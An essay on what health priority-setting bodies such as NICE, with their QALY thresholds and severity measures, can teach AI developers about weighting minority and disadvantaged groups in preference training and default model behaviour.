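# What Health Priority-Setting Bodies Can Teach About Weighting Disadvantaged Groups in AI Alignment

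## What health priority-setting bodies do and how models are trained on preferences

A priority-setting body is a public agency that assesses medical treatments and advises, or decides, whether a health system should pay for them. Economists also call these bodies health technology assessment agencies. England's is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which has done this work for 26 years. Health budgets are finite, so paying for one group of patients leaves less money for others. These bodies have therefore had to work out, in public and under challenge, how far to maximise total health and how far to favour people who are worse off. Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a choice that looks similar. People disagree about how a model should answer, and the company has to choose a default for everyone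 who hasn't asked for something different. Some people's preferences end up counting more than others', usually without anyone having written down by how much.

### One treatment before a committee

In 2016 NICE rejected Orkambi, a drug for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestive system. According to *NICE's new methods*, NICE judged that the drug's likely benefits did not justify a cost of £200,000 to £350,000 per QALY.

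A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health judged equal to it. To count QALYs, analysts give each state of health a value, with full health at 1 and death at 0, and multiply that value by the time a patient spends in the state. Under the appraisal manual of NICE (2022), which the agency last updated in March 2026, patients report their own quality of life and a representative sample of the UK public supplies the values. Take some invented figures. A patient who would live ten more years at 0.6 has 6 QALYs ahead. If a drug lifts the value to 0.7 and adds two years of life, the patient has 8.4 QALYs ahead, a gain of 2.4. (NICE also discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which this sum leaves out.)

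The cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with current care. At the lower figure for Orkambi, gaining 2.4 QALYs would cost the National Health Service (NHS) £480,000 more per patient than existing care. NICE compares the cost per QALY with the highest figure it normally accepts, a threshold that was £20,000 to £30,000 in 2016.

The threshold exists because of opportunity cost, which is the health other patients lose when money is spent on one treatment instead of theirs. If the NHS could buy a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, the £480,000 spent on the drug would buy 16 QALYs for other people. Paying for the drug would gain 2.4 QALYs and lose 16, a net loss to the population of 13.6. The patients who lose are hard to identify because nobody can say in advance whose operation the NHS will delay. The main moral defence of the method is that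 it counts these patients. *NICE's new methods* acknowledges that the approach has critics but describes it as generally accepted, because it gives due weight both to the people who would benefit from a new technology and to those whose health would suffer if the NHS funded it.

The calculation is only as reliable as the £30,000 threshold. NICE acknowledges in its manual that it lacks complete information about the costs and QALYs of every competing programme, so it uses a range. In 2026 the government raised that range to £25,000 to £35,000, which NICE notes no earlier government had done. NICE says elected ministers should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. The change will probably have a modest effect, because NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects to approve three to five more. Orkambi's 2016 cost per QALY would still be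 far above the new range.

A committee makes the judgement rather than applying a formula. NICE recruits its members by open advertisement, initially for three years, from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies, regulation and the lay public. They read the company's evidence and an independent academic group's review of it, and they hear from doctors and patients. The committee normally recommends a treatment that costs less than £25,000 per QALY if it trusts the estimate. Above that, it must consider how certain the figure is, which benefits the QALY doesn't capture and whether the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case. It must also explain its reasoning in the published guidance. If it recommends a treatment, regulations require the NHS to fund it, normally within three months.

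In its standard analysis, NICE gives every QALY the same weight, whoever receives it. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017), in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, call this principle, "a QALY is a QALY", a value judgement. They describe the aim behind it, the greatest total health, as one view of what is fair. Equal weighting is appealing because a year of a poor patient's life counts as much as a year of a rich patient's. But maximising the total leaves out how the gains are distributed. Suppose one programme adds 100 QALYs in a prosperous city and another, for the same money, adds 80 in a remote region where people die younger and clinics cost more to run. Equal weighting favours the city. Choosing the region means valuing a QALY there at least 1.25 times as much as one in the city, and choosing the city in effect sets a lower weight. NICE departs from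 equal weighting in some cases, such as very severe conditions, where it multiplies the QALYs gained by up to 1.7.

### How raters' comparisons become a model's behaviour

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that all later training is called post-training, which includes teaching the model to follow instructions and training it on people's preferences. Developers use these preferences because they have no formula for a good answer. The textbook describes preference data as a proxy for values that nobody can write down precisely.

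The classic version has three steps, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out before analysing what they do to minority views:

1. Raters, the people whose judgements the developer uses, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. Under the usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's.
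3. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The symbol β stands for the strength of the penalty.

A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, it produces the same result.

All of this is harmless when people agree, but when they disagree, the method assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting judgments are noisy observations of one shared truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Most methods for learning rewards from comparisons still make this assumption, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

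Suppose a user asks whether to take a job in another city when an ageing parent wants them to stay. Answer A leans towards the job and answer B towards the parent, and 80% of raters prefer A while 20% prefer B. The scores that fit this split differ by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The gap would be the same if every rater preferred A 80% of the time, so it does not show that the 20% are particular people with a settled view. It also does not reflect how much anyone cares, because a rater who mildly prefers A and a rater who finds A insulting each count once.

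Training then widens the split. At the theoretical optimum, it multiplies the model's starting odds of giving A over B by 4 raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the multiplier is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million, so a model that began with no leaning either way gives A 99.9999% of the time. A model that began with nine-to-one odds in favour of B still gives A 99.999% of the time. Even a 60/40 split among raters becomes roughly 98/2 in a model with no initial leaning. With no penalty at all, the model gives the top-scoring answer every time, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse, borrowing the term from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Real training runs learn from sparse comparisons and need not reach the optimum, so a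 real model may keep more variety than these figures suggest, although training still pushes it towards the majority's answer.

So everyone gets A, including the people who wanted B. Nobody at the company decided to ignore the 20%, and each rater's mark entered the data with equal weight. The result is unequal because each answer gets a single score and the model is trained to produce the answer with the higher score.

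On a simple count of satisfied users, always giving A is the best available policy if the model cannot tell who wants what. Among 100 users who divide as the raters did, it satisfies 80. Slocum and colleagues show how to alter the penalty so that the model's answers match the split among raters, with A 80% of the time and B 20%. That policy satisfies an average of 68 users, made up of 64 who prefer A and 4 who prefer B. Compared with always giving A, 16 fewer people in the majority get the answer they prefer, and 4 more in the minority do. Anyone who prefers the matching policy must either count a satisfied member of the minority as worth more than four of the majority, or care about how evenly the model spreads its good answers, apart from the total. The choice between the city and the remote region involves the same kind of trade-off.

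There is also a fair case for letting the majority win. Raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. Overriding minority answers improves the model when those answers are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best at a setting between the standard one and full proportionality. But a tally of comparisons looks the same whether the 20% comes from random error or from a community with different preferences.

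Other technical decisions also shift the weights. Halpern and colleagues show that, with more than two answers, an idealised reward model ranks them by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival, as a voting method called the Borda rule does. Suppose 55% of raters rank A first, then C, then B, while 45% rank C first, then B, then A. If the three answers come up equally often in the comparisons, C gets the highest score, although most raters put A first, because every rater ranks C first or second. Many developers, however, reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the reward. In this example, that step would make A win, changing which group gets its first choice even though no rater's opinion has changed.

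Recruitment of raters matters as much. A survey of the statistics of these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists "whose preferences are being modeled" among the field's fundamental questions, and warns that ignoring differences between raters can produce a model poorly matched to its intended population. If people who prefer B make up half of a model's users but a fifth of its raters, recruitment has given each of them a weight of 0.25 relative to a user who prefers A.

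### Where written rules come in

The largest developers no longer rely only on raters; they also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document. The document contains a few hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. A default is the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests whether they do, but acknowledges that they do not yet follow it fully.

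Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution and uses it more directly. In its original technique, the model critiques and revises its own answers against the written principles, so training does not rely solely on human feedback. Claude now also uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, as raters do in the classic method.

Written rules make visible some choices that would stay hidden in a reward model, but someone still has to make them. OpenAI acknowledges that greater intelligence in a model does not settle which trade-offs between values are right. A principle such as respecting the user's family obligations would help the people who prefer B, and whoever drafts the rules decides whether to include it. OpenAI has gathered views from more than 1,000 people worldwide to inform its document, and it accepts that no single set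 of behaviours will suit everyone and that defaults are powerful. Users who want B can ask for it, but many will not know that the option exists.

### Three meanings of "disadvantaged"

A group can be a minority without being disadvantaged, but discussions of fairness in AI often use the two terms interchangeably. The example of the 20% makes them easy to confuse, but it establishes only that the people who prefer B are few in number. They might be wealthy and content with nearly everything else the model does.

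A group can instead be poorly served, meaning that the model's answers are worse for its members than for other people, either in their own judgment or on some test. Small numbers are one cause. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the problem gets worse when someone is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. But a large group can also be poorly served. This could happen to tens of millions of speakers of a language if the developer has little text and few raters in that language.

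Finally, a group can be socially disadvantaged, for example through poverty or discrimination. This disadvantage would exist even without the model, and the model may serve some members of the group very well.

Health bodies already distinguish some of these meanings. Cookson and colleagues treat concern for the severely ill and concern about social inequality in health as separate aims, which can call for different policies. Belonging to a small group matters much less in a cost-per-QALY calculation than in preference training. A QALY gained counts the same whether the patient's disease is rare or common, but a rater with a rare opinion is outvoted.

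A developer that wants to do better by disadvantaged groups therefore has to specify which kind of disadvantage it means before picking a weight. It then needs a way to decide how large the weight should be, who has the standing to set it, and what the people who lose by it can do about it. Priority-setting bodies have had to answer these questions for medicines, with mixed success. A developer would have to work out which of their answers could work for the default behaviour of a deployed model.

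## Whether choosing among users' preferences resembles rationing health care

The case for borrowing from health care is an argument from analogy. Priority-setting bodies have spent decades making trades between patients that they can defend in public. A developer makes trades between users, so it should be able to use some of the same methods. The argument needs four premises:

1. One group's gain is another group's loss.
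2. Different people's gains share a common unit.
3. Whoever decides has the authority to trade one person's gain for another's.
4. The decider can tell who belongs to which group.

All four are roughly true of NICE. For a developer, each is true of some decisions and false of others.

### When users can have different answers

Any money spent on Orkambi would have been unavailable for other patients' operations. But advising one user to take the job in another city doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a second user the case for staying with a parent. If the model had information about which answer each of its 100 users wanted, it would satisfy all 100 and would not have to choose between satisfying 80 and satisfying 68.

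Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare choosing among users' preferences to a group of friends disagreeing about where to eat. The friends can split up instead of making a minority go to a restaurant they hate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise see no great loss in each party running its own AI system if doing so has little effect on everyone else.

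This objection holds for much of what users disagree about, including length, tone, formality and a lot of personal advice. Giving the outvoted group extra weight here would needlessly take something from the majority, because a setting or a follow-up question would serve both groups. But even with personalisation, users still share several things.

One is the default, which decides the advice people get when they don't state a preference. Suppose 80 of 100 users prefer advice A and 20 prefer B, and 30% of each group use a setting to tell the model so. A default of A then doesn't suit 14 people, down from 20, but the users who say nothing still prefer A by four to one. If only 10% of the people who prefer B find the setting, the default doesn't suit 18 of them. A single default also tends to be dull. Halpern and colleagues repeat a classic complaint that Borda-style scoring can favour bland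 answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Safety limits are harder to personalise. A worker at a needle exchange may have good reason to want frank information about drug doses, but if a model gives it to anyone who claims to work at one, anyone can get it by making that claim.

Some inputs to training are also limited, as a health budget is. A developer that can afford a fixed number of comparisons can buy more from Bengali speakers only by buying fewer from someone else. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) treats accuracy as scarce too. If no available model is right about everyone, the choice of model determines who gets correct predictions.

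Finally, users' assistants affect other people, including each other's users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource. In one setting, a clinic was fully booked, and fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 booked the urgent patient on time and found the displaced patient a new slot in 84.6% of cases, compared with 70.2% for the team. In another setting, researchers shared one overnight computing budget, and the team achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent.

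Much of this was poor coordination that better instructions could fix. Across all the clinic scenarios, better instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. However, they included a rule that no agent could offer an urgent patient less than a same-day appointment. That is a priority rule, and someone had to write it for all the agents at once.

Personal agents may also share an underlying model and so make the same mistake together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave populations of 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and raised their average journey from 64 minutes to 95. Mixed groups of agents and people did better on average, but unequally. With 15 agents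 and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

### What a single model can do for everyone

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining conflict more exactly in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They work out which combinations of benefit and harm to different people a single model could produce, then choose among those combinations.

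In a hypothetical example, a model answers three equally common questions, each with two possible answers. A majority group makes up 80% of its users and a minority group the other 20%. The table shows how always giving the majority's preferred answer affects each person, compared with choosing answers by coin toss.

| Question | Majority member | Minority member |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +3 |
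| Second | +2 | −1 |
| Third | +1 | −3 |

Always giving the other answer reverses the signs, and mixing the two answers gives values in between. A model that follows the majority on all three questions therefore gives each majority member a welfare of 6 and each minority member −1. Each possible model is a point on a graph with the majority's welfare on one axis and the minority's on the other. These points fill a convex hexagon centred on the coin-tossing model, so any weighted average of two possible outcomes is also possible.

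Wojtowicz and colleagues draw their version in terms of features of the answers and calculate each person's welfare from those features. They prove that the possible impacts form a shape of this kind, called a convex polytope, for any number of people.

Maximising total welfare means going as far as possible in one direction, which leads to a corner. With everyone weighted equally, the best corner is (6, −1), where the average user gets 4.6 and the minority does worse than it would with a coin toss. Giving the minority's answer to the third question instead leads to the corner (4, 5), where the average is 4.2. Along the edge between these corners, one group can gain only if the other loses, as with a fixed health budget.

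A developer could set a floor requiring that the minority do no worse than with a coin toss. The best model that meets this floor gives the majority's answer to the third question five times in six. The majority's score falls from 6 to 5.67, the minority's rises from −1 to 0, and the average falls by only 0.07. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor that changes the outcome has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, the floor is equivalent to counting each minority member 1.33 times as much as a majority member.

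A weight used without a floor is cruder. In this example, any weight below 1.33 changes nothing. Any weight between 1.33 and 8 gives the minority its answer to the third question every time, and above 8 the answer to the second question changes too. Weights of 2 and 5 therefore produce the same answers, while moving from 1.3 to 1.4 changes the answer to the third question. With thousands of varied questions, the answers would change in much smaller steps as the weight rose, but a developer would still need to check how a weight affects the answers before defending its size.

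The conflict exists only because the model gives both groups the same answers. If it could tell them apart, it could give the majority 6 and the minority 7, a point well outside the shape.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to real choices, including 2,387 people's comparisons of language-model answers. Standard preference training and maximising total welfare both left some of these people worse off than random answers would have. Welfare floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare, because a small number of people were hard to protect without making everyone else worse off. The theory assumes that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Ignoring some simple curvature in this relationship reduced welfare by at most 4% on the four datasets they tried. Omitting a feature that matters to people would be a more serious problem.

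### Need, preference and the missing unit

The scores in the table were invented. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate real ones from people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives someone who always chooses the same way a larger score than someone who wavers. The method therefore uses decisiveness as a proxy for how much a person has at stake. They also show that, under standard preference training, raters can gain by reporting stronger preferences than they hold.

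A QALY does not depend on how badly a patient wants the drug. This matters because, as Scanlon (1975) argues in *Preference and urgency*, if we compare people's claims purely by their preferences, we badly misjudge how morally urgent those claims are. His best-known example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but his claim on other people for help building it is still weaker than a hungry person's claim for food.

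An AI user's preference can be strong without reflecting a serious need. Suppose one user is satisfied only by long answers in polished verse, and another needs help with a letter about welfare benefits in a language the model handles badly. Both may be hard to satisfy, and the first may complain more. Philosophers call the first user's problem an expensive taste, and many of them think it creates little claim on anyone else. The second user could lose an income. Distinguishing the two cases requires a scale based on need rather than strength of preference.

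Preferences can also be about other people. A patient's QALYs don't measure whether the patient wants a neighbour to go untreated, but a rater's judgments may well reflect contempt for a group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their equally weighted judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected or, where disagreement is sharp, even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The second approach could let a bigot veto a fair answer, so someone has to decide which objections count before weighting them.

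Rater data also often doesn't record what would benefit the rater. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which is a judgment about the answer. Adding up such judgments gives an overall rating of the answer's quality rather than a sum of benefits.

A developer that has no trusted unit for comparing how much people care could use a lottery. For each question, it would draw a person at random and give the answer that person would choose, so people would gain nothing by exaggerating. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, defends randomness on the grounds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. But someone would still have to judge how strong each claim is, which requires the unit the developer lacks. Lotteries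 are also wasteful. By Wojtowicz and colleagues' measure, one that gave everyone an equal chance lost 26% of the best achievable welfare on the language-model comparisons. Such a lottery does worst when a few people care intensely and the majority hardly cares, because it still usually picks the majority's answer.

The contrast with health care is less sharp than it seems, because the values in a QALY also come from preferences, those of the public. Scanlon himself found the reasons for preferring an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. NICE has a public convention about which preferences count and what they are about, and an AI developer could adopt a similar one for part of its work. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. Of these,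 interests are the closest to health. A representative sample of the public could rate how bad it is to receive a wrong drug dose, a misread legal deadline or an irritating tone, whoever receives it, but it's much harder to see what unit they would use for an answer about abortion.

### The authority to make the trade

NICE works under an Act of Parliament, and the NHS must fund what it recommends. An AI developer has contracts with its customers and obligations to its owners. One response is that these are enough, since a restaurant doesn't need a public mandate to choose its menu, and diners who dislike the menu can leave.

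The option to leave gives little protection to people who did not choose the model. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government adopting a single system that affects all its citizens. Employees whose company has picked a model are in a similar position, as are people whose landlord uses one to screen tenants. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that when AI operates in the contexts that shape people's basic prospects, it must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to its effect on the worst-off. On this view, the authority a developer needs depends on what people use its model for, and it needs very little to choose among formatting preferences.

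The most developed philosophical account, *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025), treats alignment as a matter of competing claims. It argues that two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't take seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reaches a similar position and adds that governments are best placed to make the laws.

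This answers the question of authority only if somebody carries out the process. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, preference training and written constitutions all fail to give a model's morally controversial answers political legitimacy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts lawmaking, which is in principle transparent and open to the public, with alignment choices that remain closed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also favour negotiated standards, suggest that where no agreement exists, developers could use the norms people would agree to. That is convenient for a company, because it would decide what both sides would accept.

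*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) instead argues that developers owe their users obligations like those of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must act in another person's interests. This fits a personal assistant well, but it doesn't justify rationing. A doctor owes loyalty to an individual patient, while NICE's committee has to choose between patients. A developer does both jobs, since its model advises each user and its defaults trade off users' interests against one another. The paper sensibly calls for separating conflicting functions within the company, although these would still report to the same executives.

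A developer still cannot put off the choice until it has a mandate. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but point out that developers already set weights in standard training when they choose raters. A company without public authority can still publish the weights it uses and limit deliberate departures from equal weighting to cases it can easily justify to the people who lose.

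### Finding the groups

NICE can define a patient group by diagnosis, and doctors can check who belongs to it. A deployed model usually has only the text of a conversation. Guessing a user's ethnicity or income from that text would be unreliable and intrusive, and it might be illegal.

To weight a group during training, a developer needs to know which raters belong to it, but doesn't need to recognise its members when they later use the model. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' idealised model, a developer that pools everyone's labels anonymously and equally can reach at most one result, whatever mix of questions it uses. If it keeps track of who gave each label, it can weight people differently and reach any weighted compromise between their preferences. The resulting AI behaves the same way for everyone, so it fits the majority's preferences less well whether or not a member of the protected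 group is asking.

Conitzer and colleagues distinguish groups that a developer defines in advance, such as the citizens of a country, from groups it forms afterwards from people who gave similar feedback. Groups formed afterwards capture real disagreement but may have nothing to do with disadvantage. For example, the people who prefer one response might be surgeons. A developer can use poverty or language to define groups in advance, but their members may disagree with each other as much as with anyone else.

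There may also be too little data. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much each person's participation helped or harmed every other person, then repeated the estimate on two random halves of the data. For choices about allocating kidneys, where each person had made about 480 comparisons, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90. For language-model answers, with about 57 comparisons each, they correlated at 0.39. A developer with data of that quality could probably draw some conclusions about large groups, but it should be wary of claiming to know which individuals its training harms.

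### Conditions for transfer

A practice from health care can transfer to a model's default behaviour if it meets four conditions:

1. People who want different things must be stuck with a shared decision, even after the developer has offered settings and trained the model to ask. The developer must also be able to estimate who loses and by how much.
2. The practice must count benefits in a unit that describes what happens to people, such as tasks completed or injuries avoided. The strength of their wishes is not enough, and their wishes about how others should fare must stay out of it.
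3. The practice must need no more authority than a private company has, or the company must be able to obtain that authority from outside, for example through a public mandate backed by a right of appeal.
4. The developer must be able to identify the group at the stage where the practice applies, using data good enough to tell a community from random error.

Improving medication advice in a poorly served language does well on all four conditions. The labelling budget is shared, errors can be counted, the text shows which language is being used, and hardly anyone would dispute a company's right to correct wrong doses. The question about the job and the parent fails the first condition, because the model can ask the user what matters to them. Frank information about drug doses is a harder case. The limit is shared and its effects on overdoses are measurable in principle, but the model cannot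 verify who is asking, and a company has little standing to decide how many deaths in one group would justify preventing more in another.

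## Who counts as worse off

A priority-setting body has to define "worse off" before it can favour people who are. Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and England have settled on different definitions. The choice matters because two reasonable definitions can rank the same two patients in opposite order.

### Two patients and five measures

The two most widely used measures need only two numbers. Call N the QALYs that patients could expect without the disease, and D the QALYs they can expect with it under current care. Then:

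- Absolute shortfall = N − D
- Proportional shortfall = (N − D) / N

Absolute shortfall is measured in QALYs, while proportional shortfall is a share that runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for immediate death. *Quantifying Disease Severity in Health Technology Assessment in Japan* (Enami, Yuasa and Ikeda, 2025) calculates N from life tables and population surveys. For each future year, it multiplies the time that people of the patient's age and sex live in that year by their average quality of life, then discounts the results and adds them up. D comes from the same analysis that supplies the cost per QALY.

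The table applies these formulas to two invented patients. A 30-year-old's 20 expected QALYs may look low because the figure includes the kind of discount that NICE applies to future health.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs expected without the disease (N) | 20 | 9 |
| QALYs expected with the disease (D) | 6 | 0.9 |
| Absolute shortfall | 14 | 8.1 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.70 | 0.90 |
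| Lifetime QALYs, if healthy until now | 36 | 70.9 |

The younger patient is worse off by absolute shortfall, and the older one by proportional shortfall. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues) explains that NICE calculates both shortfalls and uses whichever gives the higher weight. Both patients would therefore qualify for some extra priority.

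A third measure is nearness to death, which depends on D alone. It favours the 70-year-old, who has less than one QALY left, and it would count a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old as equally badly off if both had six months to live. Until 2022 NICE had a roughly similar rule for patients expected to live less than 24 months.

A fourth measure counts health over a whole lifetime, past years included. The 30-year-old is then far worse off, with 36 QALYs in total against 70.9. (These totals add discounted future years to undiscounted past ones, which is untidy but doesn't affect the order.)

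Social deprivation, the fifth, is missing from the table because N and D contain no information about whether either patient is poor.

### Why anyone would count a proportion

The case for absolute shortfall is that bigger losses matter more. *Clarifying meanings of absolute and proportional shortfall with examples* (2013), a note from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, quotes a Department of Health official who argued that society cares about how much quality of life people lose and for how long.

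But older people have fewer years to lose, so an absolute measure nearly always ranks them lower. In one of OHE's examples, a chronic condition halves quality of life without shortening life. A 20-year-old with 70 years ahead loses 35 QALYs, and an 85-year-old with 5 years ahead loses 2.5. If priority rose in line with absolute shortfall, the younger patient would get 14 times as much priority for the same illness. Proportional shortfall is 0.5 for both. The economists who developed this proportional measure argued that health prospects differ because of age as well as illness, and that differences due to age are not always unfair.

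The Netherlands adopted the proportional measure partly for this reason. *Looking back and moving forward* (Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer, 2018) describes it as a compromise between concern for people with poor prospects and for those who have had little healthy life. The measure's developers thought that counting lifetime health discriminated against the elderly more than policymakers wanted.

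Age still matters under this compromise. If a passing illness costs two people 2 QALYs each, the younger one, with 60 QALYs ahead, has a proportional shortfall of 3%, and the older one, with 10 ahead, has a shortfall of 20%, so the same loss counts for six times as much in the older person. *Balancing equity and efficiency in the Dutch basic benefits package* (van de Wetering, Stolk and colleagues, 2011) points to a similar quirk with sex. Women live longer than men, so the same loss at the same age is a smaller proportion of a woman's remaining health. It is hard to see why a woman with breast cancer should have a weaker claim than a man of the same age who loses as much to prostate cancer.

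### The argument from a single life

The main philosophical objection to proportional shortfall is that it can treat an early death as no worse than a late one. Van de Wetering and colleagues, who broadly support the Dutch approach, concede that a 3-year-old losing 80 years gets the same score as an 80-year-old losing 3. Both score 1 because both lose all the years they had left, though most people would say that the child loses more.

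A defender could answer that this reaction is just a preference for the young, which the measure is meant to restrain. Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, responds with an example in which both losses could happen to the same person. Suppose everyone can expect 80 years of full health. A 40-year-old who will die at 50 loses 30 of 40 remaining years, or 75%. A 70-year-old who will die at 72.5 loses 7.5 of 10, also 75%. Now suppose they are the same woman, who either dies at 50 or survives that illness and dies of another at 72.5. By proportional shortfall, the two illnesses are equally severe. Yet if she dies at 50, she loses the same 7.5 years she would lose by dying at 72.5, plus another 22.5 years of good health. Since only one person is involved, a preference for young people over old people can't explain why the earlier death seems worse.

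The usual reply is that time becomes more valuable as it runs out, so 2.5 extra years at 70 might be worth as much as 10 at 40. Ehlert compares this to a man whose headphones have ten minutes of battery left and who chooses his last songs carefully. If scarcity made those minutes more valuable, recharging the headphones would make them less valuable. But the man is plainly better off with more listening time, even if he savours each song less.

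A better defence, which Ehlert doesn't consider, is that severity could measure the strength of a person's claim on a shared budget at a particular moment, rather than how bad an outcome is for them. The woman's two deaths are then equally severe in the sense that she has an equally strong claim to help at 40 and at 70. This is coherent, but it needs an account of why claims should depend on proportions, and van de Wetering and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of justice provides one. They argue on pragmatic grounds that every principle gives strange results in some cases, that the Dutch one had political support, and that officials could add age weights if the public wanted them.

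This public support looks weak. Reckers-Droog and colleagues found seven studies that tested for it. The only one with strong results surveyed 65 Dutch policymakers, researchers and students, and lifetime health fitted their rankings slightly better still. The other six used larger samples of the general public and found modest support at best.

Even so, absolute shortfall may not be right in every case. A 20-year-old whose condition takes a quarter of the 22 QALYs ahead of them has an absolute shortfall of 5.5. An 80-year-old who will die this week loses all 5 of their remaining QALYs. By the absolute measure, the 20-year-old, who could hold down a job and play football, is worse off than the 80-year-old on their deathbed. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that nearness to death, or the proportion lost, matters in itself.

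Ehlert also describes a case that is a problem for both measures. A doctor can save either a baby who would otherwise die at 1 or a child who would otherwise die at 15, and whoever survives will live to 80. The baby has the larger absolute and proportional shortfall. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that the older child's death is worse because a 15-year-old has plans and a sense of the future that a newborn lacks, neither of which the shortfall formulas take into account.

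### Counting the past

Both shortfalls cover only future health, whereas the "fair innings" view, popularised by the British economist Alan Williams, covers the whole of life. In cricket, an innings is a player's turn at batting. *One and done?* quotes Williams as holding that dying is always a misfortune for someone who wants to live but is "not a tragedy" in old age. On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, and people who have had it should give way to those who may not. Williams, who was elderly himself, included his own generation among those who should show restraint.

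This view often favours the young, but not always. OHE compares a 57-year-old who has been healthy until now and will lose 24 QALYs with a 77-year-old who will lose only 4. If the older patient has spent all 77 years at half of full health, they have already lost 38.5 QALYs, so their lifetime loss is 42.5, compared with 24 for the younger patient.

Norway came close to adopting such a measure. *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* (Barra, Broqvist and colleagues, 2019) reports that a government commission proposed in 2014 to count the lifetime QALYs a patient stood to lose, past and future, against a norm of 80. A previously healthy 85-year-old would have had no loss to count, however painful the illness. The proposal met a hostile reception, and in 2015 a second commission replaced it with absolute shortfall, which counts only future losses and does not use the norm of 80. In Sweden,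 the overriding principle of human dignity forbids officials to consider a patient's age, and they have generally read this as ruling out even absolute shortfall.

The dignity objection came up again during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals planned for intensive care shortages. *Systemising triage* reports that guidelines in Australia and New Zealand used fair innings to choose between patients of similar clinical priority, while Spain's health ministry rejected it as a violation of equal dignity. The standard reply is that age differs from race or sex because everyone who is old was once young, and so had the same advantage then. This reply has some merit, but it holds only if the rule was in force when they were young.

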